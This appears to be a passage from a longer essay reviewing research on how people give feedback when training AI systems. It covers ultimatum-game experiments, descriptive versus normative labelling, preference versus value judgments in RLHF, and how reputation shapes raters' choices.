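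Punishment is also more than a message. In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Letting players tell their partners how they felt reduced the punishment of betrayal but did not come close to eliminating it. This suggests that punishers wanted some things they could not get by expressing their feelings.

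What people infer from a punishment also depends on who imposes it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, told 358 people about authorities in imaginary societies who punished unfamiliar acts, such as "daxing". If the authority cared about justice, people who had no prior view of the act took the punishment as a sign that it was wrong, and a harsher punishment as a sign that it was worse. They drew much weaker conclusions if the authority did not particularly care about justice. A reward model that pools anonymous ratings cannot adjust for who gave each rating.

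### Do people teach AI systems in the same way?

Ho and colleagues did not tell participants that they were training an AI, and people might treat a machine more like a device that just responds to inputs than like a dog. Recent work on robots suggests otherwise, but none of it directly tests whether people use feedback as incentives or as messages.

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by reinforcement, one to clean a room and the other to push medication across a table. Observers described the robots as having goals and knowledge and deliberating about what to do. People who think this about a learner have good reason to send it messages. However, the questionnaire asked what goals and knowledge the robot had, which encourages such answers.

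The same participants also wrote down how they would help each robot learn. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, sorted their 204 answers into five kinds of teaching signal. Reward and punishment was only one kind; the others were correcting the robot, demonstrating the task, giving it information such as a map, and deliberately leaving it alone. Participants couldn't actually intervene, so the study shows what people would like to do, not how they use a rating button when that is all they have.

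### Sending a message can be a rational choice

A defender of reward-rational choice can accept all these results. If a teacher wants the dog to go home and believes it understands praise, then praising each correct step is a good choice. The teacher is choosing what to tell the dog, and the mistake was to assume that the teacher was choosing how much to reward it.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, model a punisher who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with utility in place of reward. The utility includes the costs and benefits of punishing, plus a term for how likely the punishment is to give observers the impression the punisher wants. The model can therefore treat punishment as a message by changing what the punisher cares about, while keeping the same formula for choice.

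Pedagogic models apply the same idea to teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates them with a person who shows a robot where it may walk. The robot has already learned that pavement is allowed, but not whether grass is. A *literal* human takes any good route, so if grass is allowed, they walk on it half the time and on pavement the other half. A *pedagogic* human chooses the route that will teach the robot most, so if grass is allowed, they always walk on it. If grass is forbidden, both humans keep to the pavement.

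Suppose the robot sees someone walk on the pavement and initially thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If it assumes a literal human, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. If it assumes a pedagogic human, the probability rises to 1, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. The second inference is better if the person is teaching, but if they were just walking to work, it makes the robot certain on very little evidence.

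Milli and Dragan proved that, when human and robot share the same goal, mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is never better than the opposite mistake, and can be worse. The proof compares three pairs:

1. A pedagogic human with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot, because the pedagogic human has adapted their behaviour to that robot.
2. A literal human with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.
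3. So a pedagogic human with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot.

Milli and Dragan then tested the models on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people earned points only for their own route, while others knew that a learner would study it. The literal robot inferred the rewards at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot, even from people who were trying to teach, though in their case the difference was not significant. Part of the reason was that people vary, and the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who were trying to teach. In simulations, this much variation cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did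 not identify.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's routes better did not help either. Bayes' rule uses only how much more likely a route is under one reward function than under another, and a model can get better at predicting routes while getting worse at estimating those ratios.

This is a reason not to assume that people are skilled teachers, but it does not justify learning like the dog that walks back and forth for biscuits. Milli and Dragan studied demonstrations, and even their literal robot treats what a person does as evidence about the reward, not as the reward itself. They suggest making robots that are easier to teach, and later work gives this some support. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught more informatively when the AI learner tracked what they thought it believed and gave them feedback accordingly, though many did not notice a difference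 between the learners.

Defenders of the reply therefore give up the literal reward reading, in which a biscuit or a thumbs-up is an amount of reward for the learner to collect. Jeon and colleagues had already given this up when they read blame as a comparison with the behaviour the person expected. Defenders also have to accept that feedback can't be interpreted without a view of what the teacher thinks the learner knows and how the teacher expects it to respond. They keep the idea that feedback is a choice the person makes because it serves some aim, and they still use Bayes' rule to infer the aim from the choice.

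They may also want to keep the assumption that the message is about a reward function, but the dog experiments do not require it. One version of the learner that inferred a target behaviour considered only behaviours that would be optimal for some assignment of rewards to tiles, and the other considered every possible behaviour. People taught the second version faster, because the first tended to conclude from early praise that the path itself was rewarding. Assuming that a reward lay behind the message therefore slowed learning in this small task, although the first version could still recover.

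A message that a step was "correct" also doesn't explain why it was correct. The owner might want the dog indoors, or might be enforcing a household rule about the flowerbeds that they privately think is silly.

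## Does feedback change when people are enforcing a rule?

To test whether enforcing a rule, such as the one about the flowerbeds, changes people's feedback, researchers can vary only whether people think they are upholding a standard. If feedback reflects only how much people like each outcome, it should change little.

In one study, some players of a bargaining game were told that their choices would train an AI, and they became stricter. In another, people who judged whether a picture broke a rule were more lenient than people who judged whether it showed the things the rule forbids.

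### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, such as $10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

Responders often refuse $1, even though someone who cared only about money would accept it, since the alternative is nothing. *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game* gives typical figures from earlier research: proposers offer 40% of the money on average, responders reject 16% of offers, and an offer of around 20% has about an even chance of being rejected.

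In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. This makes the game useful for studying feedback, because the responder has to give up money to punish the proposer. Someone who gives a thumbs-down gives up nothing, so it is hard to know how much they care.

### Paying to teach an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analysed the choices of 213 people who played 24 rounds online, always as the responder. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair.

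The researchers told 110 of the participants that an AI would learn from their answers and that they would meet this AI in a later session. A webcam icon and a line of text reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 were not told about any training. Everyone received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly drawn round, and the later session would pay 15%.

The people training an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly on fair offers. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI also made no significant difference.

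Rejecting a low offer might have been a good investment. Rejecting $3 cost a participant 15 cents if that round was drawn. If the rejection taught the AI to offer $5 instead, the same participant could earn 75 cents in the later session rather than 45.

To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 339 people and added a group whose AI would face other participants but not the people who trained it. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. The differences from the control group were around two thirds of a standard deviation, larger than in the first experiment.

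Both training groups also accepted fewer of the "fair" offers, which had not happened in the first experiment. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to the $4 offers, which they defined as fair but which were still less than half. Some participants may have been holding the AI to an equal split.

According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the results were similar in a version where nobody in the study would ever encounter the trained AI. If so, neither personal gain nor the hope that strangers will train an AI well in return can fully explain the results.

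### When fairness and good teaching come apart

In these experiments, rejecting a low offer was a sensible way to teach an AI to make better ones. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) removed this reason for rejecting low offers in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* Across three experiments, they told some participants that the AI would learn to respond to proposals rather than make them. Either the participants or other people would make those proposals in a later session.

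Suppose a participant rejects an offer of $2 and the AI learns to do the same. When the participant later proposes to keep $8, the AI refuses and the participant gets nothing. Participants rejected unfair offers even though someone who wanted money should accept the $2, both to get the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later.

Treiman and colleagues concluded that people training an AI rely more on intuition, which social norms shape, than on deliberate calculation. The experiments make it hard to argue that people were seeking personal gain, but we can't tell from the choices alone how much thought went into them. A participant might have decided, after careful thought, that an AI ought to refuse unfair offers, including their own.

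Results from dictator games, in which one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse, are more mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), dictators made 30 choices, which a real algorithm then used to make a 31st choice with real payoffs. Dictators were no less selfish when told that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair of players, or when their own later pay also depended on what that pair earned. They chose more fairly only when there was also a 50% chance that they would swap places with the other player for that later pay.

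This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ultimatum game results, because even the comparison group in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment knew that an algorithm was learning from their choices. The experiment therefore tested whether participants cared who the training would affect, and mostly they didn't. Similarly, Treiman and colleagues' participants acted alike whether the AI would face them or someone else. The dictators also had nobody to punish. If people teach fairness mainly by refusing unfair treatment, we should expect them to teach it less in a game that gives them nothing to refuse.

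### Norm enforcement, anger or habit?

The rejections are most naturally read as people enforcing a norm of fair division. A rival explanation, from a prominent theory of the ultimatum game, is that low offers make responders angry and they punish the proposer. Anger may well explain why anyone turns down $2. But the training and control groups saw the same range of offers, so anger can explain the difference between the groups only if people get angrier, or act on their anger more readily, when an AI is learning from them.

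Habit is another possible explanation. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again rejected more unfair offers when training an AI. Those who had trained an AI stayed stricter when they played again, even though the researchers told them that this time nobody would use their answers for training. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* adds that the sessions were two or three days apart. It also reports that people rejected more offers even in a version without the webcam icon, which the researchers had removed so that participants would feel less watched.

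Treiman and colleagues think the new behaviour had become habitual. That is possible, though the first session lasted only about five minutes. Participants might instead have changed their minds about which offers are acceptable. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* provides some evidence that standards of fairness can shift like this, reporting that people can acquire an aversion to unequal splits by learning what someone else prefers. Or participants may just have repeated what they did last time. In any case, habit cannot explain why the two groups differed in the first session.

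People kept rejecting offers when no AI was learning from their choices, which also counts against the idea that they did so only to send the AI a message. A norm explains this better, because someone who has come to see a $2 offer as unacceptable has a reason to refuse it whether or not an AI is learning.

The norm explanation is also incomplete, because people in the control group presumably disliked unfair offers too, yet accepted more of them. Something about training an AI must have made people more willing to act on the norm. Perhaps they started to see each choice as an example for the AI to follow, as a parent might wait for the green light on an empty road because a child is there.

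WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* notes that the researchers did not ask participants why they acted as they did. In it, Kool suggested that people may have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without thinking about the consequences, and could have been "taking the easy way out". This is a reasonable warning, but the explanation is incomplete, because if rejecting were simply the easy option, the control group should have done it just as often.

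The most recent experiments suggest that whether feedback changes depends partly on attention. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, some people could choose whether to let their answers train an AI and whether to read about how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most skipped the reading. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. The readers chose to read, so they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Still, just knowing that an AI is learning may not be enough to change what people do. The second experiment found that long and short notices had similar effects.

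The stakes were also tiny. With one round in 24 drawn for payment, rejecting a $3 offer in the 2023 experiments cost less than a cent on average. People accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so these results don't show whether participants had a commitment they would keep if it cost them real money. A better test of the norm explanation would change the norm. If researchers told participants that the proposers had earned the $10 by working, people who were enforcing a rule about fair division might accept a $3 offer.

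### What the rejections teach a reward model

Suppose a responder who is not training an AI accepts $2 half the time, which is about typical. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model infers that accepting and rejecting have the same reward. Now suppose that the same person, when training an AI, accepts only 35% of the time. (This figure is invented for illustration.) The model infers that accepting is worse than rejecting by

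ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

although the money on offer is the same in both cases.

How much harm this does depends on what the AI is for. If it will accept or reject offers on the person's behalf, it may reject every $2 offer, even though the person would accept about half of them. If it will make offers, the stricter choices may be the better guide, because they show how the person wants it to behave. Treiman and colleagues tend to describe the shift as a bias in the training data, which fits the first system better than the second. In the Government Technology article, Treiman gave an example where it would clearly be a bias. People who know they are training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, but in a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that never does so could be more dangerous.

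A defender of reward-rational choice can say that the modeller used the wrong grounding. For someone training an AI, a rejection stands for "an AI that doesn't make offers like this" as well as "we both get nothing". This is a good reply to the 2023 results but a weaker one to the 2025 experiments, where the correct grounding for a rejection is an AI that will refuse the participant's own greedy proposals. Even with that grounding, a reward function that counts only the participant's earnings would predict the wrong choice, so the modeller would have to add a term for fairness.

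That term would also have to vary between people. If readers of the notice reject more offers than everyone else, fitting one model to both groups will produce an average concern for fairness that is too weak for the readers and too strong for the rest. More data of the same kind would only make that average more precise.

### Judging the rule and judging the facts

The responders in the ultimatum game used their own idea of fairness, but in many labelling jobs the developer supplies the rule. For example, a company might want to remove forum comments that contain threats. It could ask people whether each comment breaks the rule, or it could ask whether each comment contains a threat and let a computer apply the rule. The second method looks more objective, and one would expect both to flag the same comments.

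Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. They made up four rules, each forbidding three things.

| Setting | What the rule forbids | Average gap between the two kinds of label |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirts | About 10 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
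| Dogs in an apartment building | Being large; being badly groomed; looking aggressive | About 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

Each setting had 2,000 pictures or comments. For each one, 20 people in the *descriptive* condition, who did not see the rule, said whether each of the three features was present. If a person ticked any of them, the researchers recorded a violation. Another 20 people, in the *normative* condition, read the rule, said whether the picture or comment broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. This produced 40,000 judgments per condition in each setting.

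The gap in the table is the average difference, regardless of direction, between the shares of people whose answers amounted to "violation", in percentage points. The direction was mostly the same. People who judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 points on average for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. They were also less likely to report the features in 11 of 12 cases.

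The two conditions differed most on borderline cases. Their answers differed significantly for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of meals where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of all comments, so the effect can be small when the rule is about language.

### Why people found fewer violations

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the answers differed because the people judging the rule knew more about the context. Whether an outfit shows a lot of skin, for example, may depend on whether the wearer is going to the office or the beach. In a third condition, people still reported only features but knew what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their answers still differed significantly from those of the people judging the rule. For meals and dogs, the added context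 made no significant difference.

The computer's step may contribute to the gap, but there is some evidence that it isn't the main cause. Someone who wrongly ticks an absent feature one time in twenty will produce a false violation 14% of the time over three features (1 − 0.95³), while someone who answers a single question about the rule has fewer chances to slip. If this were the main cause, people judging the rule should find more violations when they go through the features first. Balagopalan and colleagues had people judge the rule before or after the features on a sample of the data, and found no significant difference.

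They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are judging a violation. Describing a skirt wrongly is just a mistake, whereas wrongly saying that someone broke the dress code could harm that person. This can be put as a decision rule. Let *p* be the probability, in the judge's mind, that the skirt counts as short. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a real violation. The judge should say "violation" when the expected cost of staying silent, *pM*, is greater than the expected cost of accusing, (1 − *p*)*F*. This happens when

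p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to two thirds. Someone who is 60% sure that the skirt is short will then describe it as short but will not call it a violation.

This explanation fits the evidence well, including the larger disagreement over borderline cases, although Balagopalan and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. It is also consistent with the idea that feedback is a rational choice, since the judge is weighing the downsides of accusing someone. But the judge may like the skirt the same amount under either question.

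The researchers picked pictures and comments in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so the average gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of images or posts. The participants were also applying made-up rules they were given, so we can learn little from their answers about how often people bring their own rules to a rating task, or whether they would enforce a rule they disagreed with.

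### What the labels do to trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgments about the rule. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate in all four settings and more often predicted a violation where people judged there was none. On average, the loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data.

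These were classifiers, but a reward model trained on the same labels would make the same error. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to avoid obscene language, and 60% of raters say that an answer contains obscene language, but only 45% say that it breaks the rule. A logistic regression model would give "violation" a score of ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, if trained on the first set of labels, and ln(0.45 / 0.55), or −0.20, if trained on the second. With a cut-off at zero, the developer would penalise the answer based on the first score and allow it based on the second. Adding raters would not fix the error, because they would be answering the same question.

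The developer also cannot correct for this by assuming that people who enforce rules are always more lenient, because people training an AI in the ultimatum game became stricter. In the second experiment, they were stricter even about the borderline $4 offers. A responder knows exactly what the proposer offered, while someone judging a skirt may be unsure whether it is short. The responder was also the one treated unfairly. Either difference could explain why only the people judging skirts gave the benefit of the doubt, but no experiment here varied the two separately.

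Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset disclose the question the labellers answered. This would be easy enough for a dataset about a dress code, but a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer usually comes with no question. One user may press it to report that the answer was rude, and another to say that the chatbot should not have been allowed to give it.

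## What is lost when a judgment of value is recorded as a preference?

A developer who does ask raters a question still has to decide what to ask. Suppose a user writes, "In one sentence, how should I tell my landlord I'm moving out?" Answer A is one sentence with a good joke. Answer B is three sentences and warns that a tenant who gives notice only by phone could lose the deposit. Under the rater guidelines, a helpful answer keeps to the length the user asked for. The same rater could then make the following choices without being inconsistent.

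| Question | Choice | Rater's reason | What would show that the rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you want to read? | A | It is funnier | Almost nothing, if the rater did enjoy A more |
| Which is better? | B | It could save the deposit | The user's contract allows notice by phone |
| Which meets the standard for helpfulness? | A | It keeps to one sentence | The guidelines make an exception for costly mistakes |

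A colleague can't argue the rater out of enjoying a joke, but can point to the contract or the guidelines, and the rater should then change the other two answers. People can also make such judgments against their own tastes, as this rater does in calling B better while finding it dull. Comparison data preserve none of this. The first and third questions both produce the record "A over B", but their records would differ for the next pair if the one-sentence answer were the dull one.

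### The price of a bird

Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to put a price on nature. In a contingent valuation survey, people state what they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as the survival of an obscure species. Supporters of the method treat the amount as a preference, like a shopper's. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that the amount expresses an attitude. It shows how strongly someone feels for or against something, on a scale that happens to be in dollars.

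The best-known evidence Kahneman and colleagues cite is a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and others, in which different groups stated what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The amount per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Kahneman and colleagues think people pictured one exhausted bird soaked in oil and chose an amount that matched their reaction to that picture, which doesn't depend on the number of birds.

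They also describe a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum each judged public problems on one of four scales: what they would pay, how far they supported action, how important the problem was, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The 37 problems ranked in much the same order on all four scales, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. This is weaker evidence than the bird example, because someone with ordinary economic preferences would also pay more to solve a problem they thought important.

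The scales did not overlap completely, either. In a study of 899 people who judged imaginary lawsuits, the severity of the harm changed how harshly they wanted to punish a company but not how outrageous they found its behaviour. The company's size changed only the damages in dollars. So people do answer the specific question they are asked, even when one strong feeling drives most of their answers.

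Defenders of the surveys replied that the bird study was badly designed. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that its questionnaire also described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so anyone who went by the percentages had little reason to pay more. Another economist, Richard Carson, reviewed the field in 1997 and concluded that in most surveys that varied the amount of a good, people were willing to pay more for larger amounts. Kahneman and colleagues themselves cite a study of chlorinated drinking water in which a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the average sum from $3.78 to $15.23.

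This answers the charge that people ignore scale. It is weaker evidence that the sums measure value, because they rose only fourfold while the risk rose 600-fold, or about 16% each time the risk doubled. Economists don't expect payments to rise in strict proportion to risk, because people have limited budgets, but $15 is too small a sum for limited budgets to explain much of the gap.

Raters who compare two AI answers have an advantage over the people in the bird survey because they see both options. Kahneman and colleagues found that people take more notice of quantity when they can compare several cases. But comparison can also reverse the order in which people rank things. They asked 100 people about damage to coral reefs and about a cancer affecting the elderly. Those who judged the reefs first expected more satisfaction from helping (3.54) than those who judged the cancer first (2.84).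 Among people judging their second problem, with instructions to consider both, the cancer scored higher, by 4.18 to 3.24. A developer who collects ratings of single answers could therefore get a different order from one who collects comparisons, and they can't use the Boltzmann formula to decide which order to believe.

### Consumers, citizens and things people won't trade

The philosopher Mark Sagoff had a more basic objection to pricing nature. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wilderness in California. Few wanted to visit the wilderness as it was, and many would have enjoyed the resort. Yet almost all thought the government was wrong to approve the plan.

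Sagoff argued that people have preferences as consumers, about what they want for themselves, and judgments as citizens, about what their society should do. A citizen's judgment is a claim that others can dispute, so he thought we should assess it by the reasons for it, not by how much the citizen would pay. Similarly, a court would learn nothing about a defendant's guilt by having the jurors bid for a verdict.

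The students' objection to the resort is not a consumer preference, because a student who learned that the resort would do no ecological damage might withdraw it without wanting to ski any more than before. This holds even though an economist can describe the students as wanting two things, skiing and an unspoilt valley, and say that a good survey would find out which they wanted more. There is still good reason to be careful about how much weight to give such judgments, since the students gave up nothing by objecting, and some might have changed their verdict if they had owned a hotel nearby.

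The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997), studied values that people say they will not trade for anything, particularly money. Someone who thinks it is corrupt to put a price on a species may write "$0" on a survey, the same answer as someone who doesn't care. Recording an infinite price would be no better, because a person who valued a forest infinitely could never drive through it and risk starting a fire. Baron and Sarah Leshner later found that people often relent when the harm is small or improbable, so a declared refusal may overstate how absolute the value is.

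A five-point scale for AI answers has the same defect, because a rater may give the lowest score both to an answer that is merely useless and to one that no assistant should ever give.

### What alignment researchers mean by value

Researchers who try to give AI systems human values rarely say whether they mean judgments of value or preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 9% based values on principles. They also found that 87% relied on maximizing utility, and 91% did not say which people's values they meant.

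These figures describe one tradition better than the whole field. The researchers found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about RLHF, and papers that build on RLHF will naturally talk about preferences. The reviewers also had trouble applying some of their questions. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but 75% of the time on whether it defined value, which is only modestly better than chance given how common "no" was. Another review, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), separates values, moral judgments and socially enforced norms, and also finds that researchers often don't specify which they mean.

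Preference datasets can also differ in what raters were told to do. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were told to rank answers based solely on their own opinions and personal preferences. The paper notes that "preference" data often come from raters who are applying someone else's rubric. Someone who pools two preference datasets may therefore be combining personal tastes with judgments of how well answers follow a rubric.

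What a developer should ask raters depends partly on why their views matter. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, provide evidence about some moral or social fact, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Raters who extend the designers' judgment or provide evidence can be wrong, and what they want is mostly a distraction. If raters have authority, what they want may matter for its own sake.

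### The norms of an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers who use RLHF confuse two kinds of judgment. Raters usually make a norm-specific judgment of how well an answer meets one standard, such as following instructions or being harmless. An all-things-considered judgment is about which answer is better overall, after the person has weighed everything that matters, including law and morality. Researchers describe the raters' data as "human preferences" and treat a high score as though it meant the answer was better overall.

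Reward models may therefore fail outside the setting in which raters made their judgments. Suppose raters reward answers for following instructions, and all the instructions they see are harmless. A reward model trained on their ratings may give a high score to an answer that helps a tenant forge a landlord's signature, because the answer does what the tenant asked.

The confusion also affects how developers combine many people's views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a system that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting these answers is a reasonable way to find out what people would enjoy, but it can't show that the system ought to produce the stories.

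Some invented figures show what happens when the question is vague. Suppose 80% of raters would enjoy the stories, but only 30% think an assistant should supply them. If a share *q* of raters take the question to be about enjoyment and the rest take it to be about what an assistant should do, the proportion who say yes is

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q

A Bradley-Terry model will favour supplying the stories whenever this exceeds one half, which happens when *q* is above 0.4. The system's policy on copyright then depends on how people happened to read the question.

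Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a system built for one task should meet the standards appropriate to that task, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet those of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user, respects values that may matter more to the user than a passing request, and may refuse to harm other people. It still learns each user's preferences, but the standards of its role determine how it uses them. If the user likes jokes, a good assistant can put the warning about the deposit in a joke, but it shouldn't leave the warning out.

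Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already collects some judgments of value but misleadingly calls them preferences. When guidelines tell raters to look for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless, the ratings are evidence about those standards. Treating them that way would change whom developers listen to. If most raters don't notice that an image is demeaning to a minority, the image will be rated harmless by majority vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom the harm would affect, partly because those people often know more about it.

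### The preferentist reply

Preferentists, who think AI systems should be aligned with what people prefer, have several answers. One is to adopt Hausman's view that a preference already takes in everything a person considers relevant. On this view, a rater who would enjoy the stories but thinks the assistant should refuse prefers refusal, all things considered. The developer asked for the wrong preference, and a clearer question would fix this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that a reward function can work in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh one value against another.

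Preferentists can also ask where the norms of a role come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate these norms, and a preferentist will say that people negotiate based on their preferences. We also shouldn't expect the negotiators to agree easily. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) presented people in five countries with conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. Participants agreed with each other least when judging situations in their own culture.

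Cameron Pattison, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, offered a more ambitious defence in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026. Pattison argues that we don't need a theory of perfect justice to reduce obvious injustices, and that RLHF works in the same piecemeal way. It compares the available options, targets clear harms and revises the system as new judgments arrive. Pattison therefore sees the lack of fixed principles as an advantage, since people disagree about principles and may need to revise them.

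Pattison is right that people can make useful comparisons without a complete ideal, but somebody has to decide what the raters are comparing. Raters who are asked "Which of these answers does less harm?" judge the answers by a specific norm, which suits piecemeal reform. Asking them "Which do you like more?" could reward the answers that the reform was meant to remove. The preferentist reply is therefore a good defence of learning from comparisons, but a weaker one of treating every comparison as the same kind of evidence.

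Negotiation also differs from adding up preferences. For example, copyright holders might get a veto over the use of their stories, and readers might accept the veto as fair while still wanting the stories. The readers' preferences would be the same as before, but they would no longer decide whether the stories could be used.

### Asking the same people twice

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of a series of contentious questions according to their own preferences. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the company's account of how its systems should behave, and found about 80% agreement. The other 20% is hard to interpret because participants said what they preferred, while the Model Spec describes what an assistant should do. Some participants may have accepted the rule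 and still liked a different answer. The obvious test is to ask the same people both what they prefer and what an assistant should do. OpenAI also notes that its design did not necessarily lead people to consider wider social effects, such as large-scale political persuasion.

Participants also ranked the same answers by what would be best for the world. For one question, whether people should stop eating beef, the released data include rankings from 14 people. Eight gave the same ranking both times, four only made or broke ties, and two reversed the order of some answers. One of those two put an answer defending beef as part of cultural heritage first for themselves but last for the world, where they preferred an answer that took no side. Fourteen people and one question can't show how often this happens, but a single ranking would have hidden the difference between this person's two judgments.

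*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected standards as well as rankings. Participants scored criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. One question came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Criteria calling for a clear moral objection and for a neutral tone that didn't scold both received positive average scores. An assistant would struggle to meet both, so asking people for standards can expose a conflict that a ranking hides, but doesn't resolve it.

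The two rankings of the beef answers may overlap because people sincerely believe that what they like is good for everyone, or because one strong feeling drove both rankings, as Kahneman and colleagues would expect. Participants also gave the second ranking straight after the first and had to write a reason for each, knowing that researchers would read it. Some may have given the personal ranking they thought a responsible person would give.

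## How much feedback is shaped by who is watching?

People can give the answer they think a responsible person would give without changing their minds. Suppose a rater finds a chatbot's joke mildly offensive, but not offensive enough to bother reporting. If a supervisor will review the ratings with names attached, the rater might report the joke, with no change in their opinion of it, because the supervisor may think worse of anyone who let it pass.

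### A model of reputation

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled how concern for reputation affects good deeds. In their model, people may do a good deed because they care about it, because someone pays them, or because they want others to think well of them. How much the deed improves their reputation depends on what observers infer from it, which depends on who else does it.

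For an unpaid yes-or-no act, such as reporting the joke, a person gains by acting when

v − c + m × (M⁺ − M⁻) > 0

Here v is how strongly the rater objects to the joke, and c is the burden of reporting it, such as the time it takes to fill in a form. M⁺ is the average objection among raters who report the joke, and M⁻ is the average among those who don't, so M⁺ − M⁻ is how much more principled a reporter looks than a non-reporter. The weight m is how visible the act is multiplied by how much people care about looking principled.

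Suppose raters' objections are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reporting costs 0.6.

1. In private, m is 0, so only raters with v above 0.6 report the joke. That is 40% of them.
2. In public, let m be 0.4. With an even spread, M⁺ − M⁻ is always 0.5, so reputation adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the gain from reporting.
3. Raters now report the joke if v is above 0.4, which is 60% of them. Reporters have an average v of 0.7 and the rest 0.2, so the difference is indeed 0.5.

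A rater with v = 0.5 would lose 0.1 by reporting the joke in private and gain 0.1 by reporting it in public. A developer who fitted a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would estimate the reward for reporting rather than staying silent as −0.41 from the private data and +0.41 from the public data. The developer couldn't correct for the audience using the public data alone, because 60% of raters would also report the joke if nobody cared about reputation and reporting cost only 0.4.

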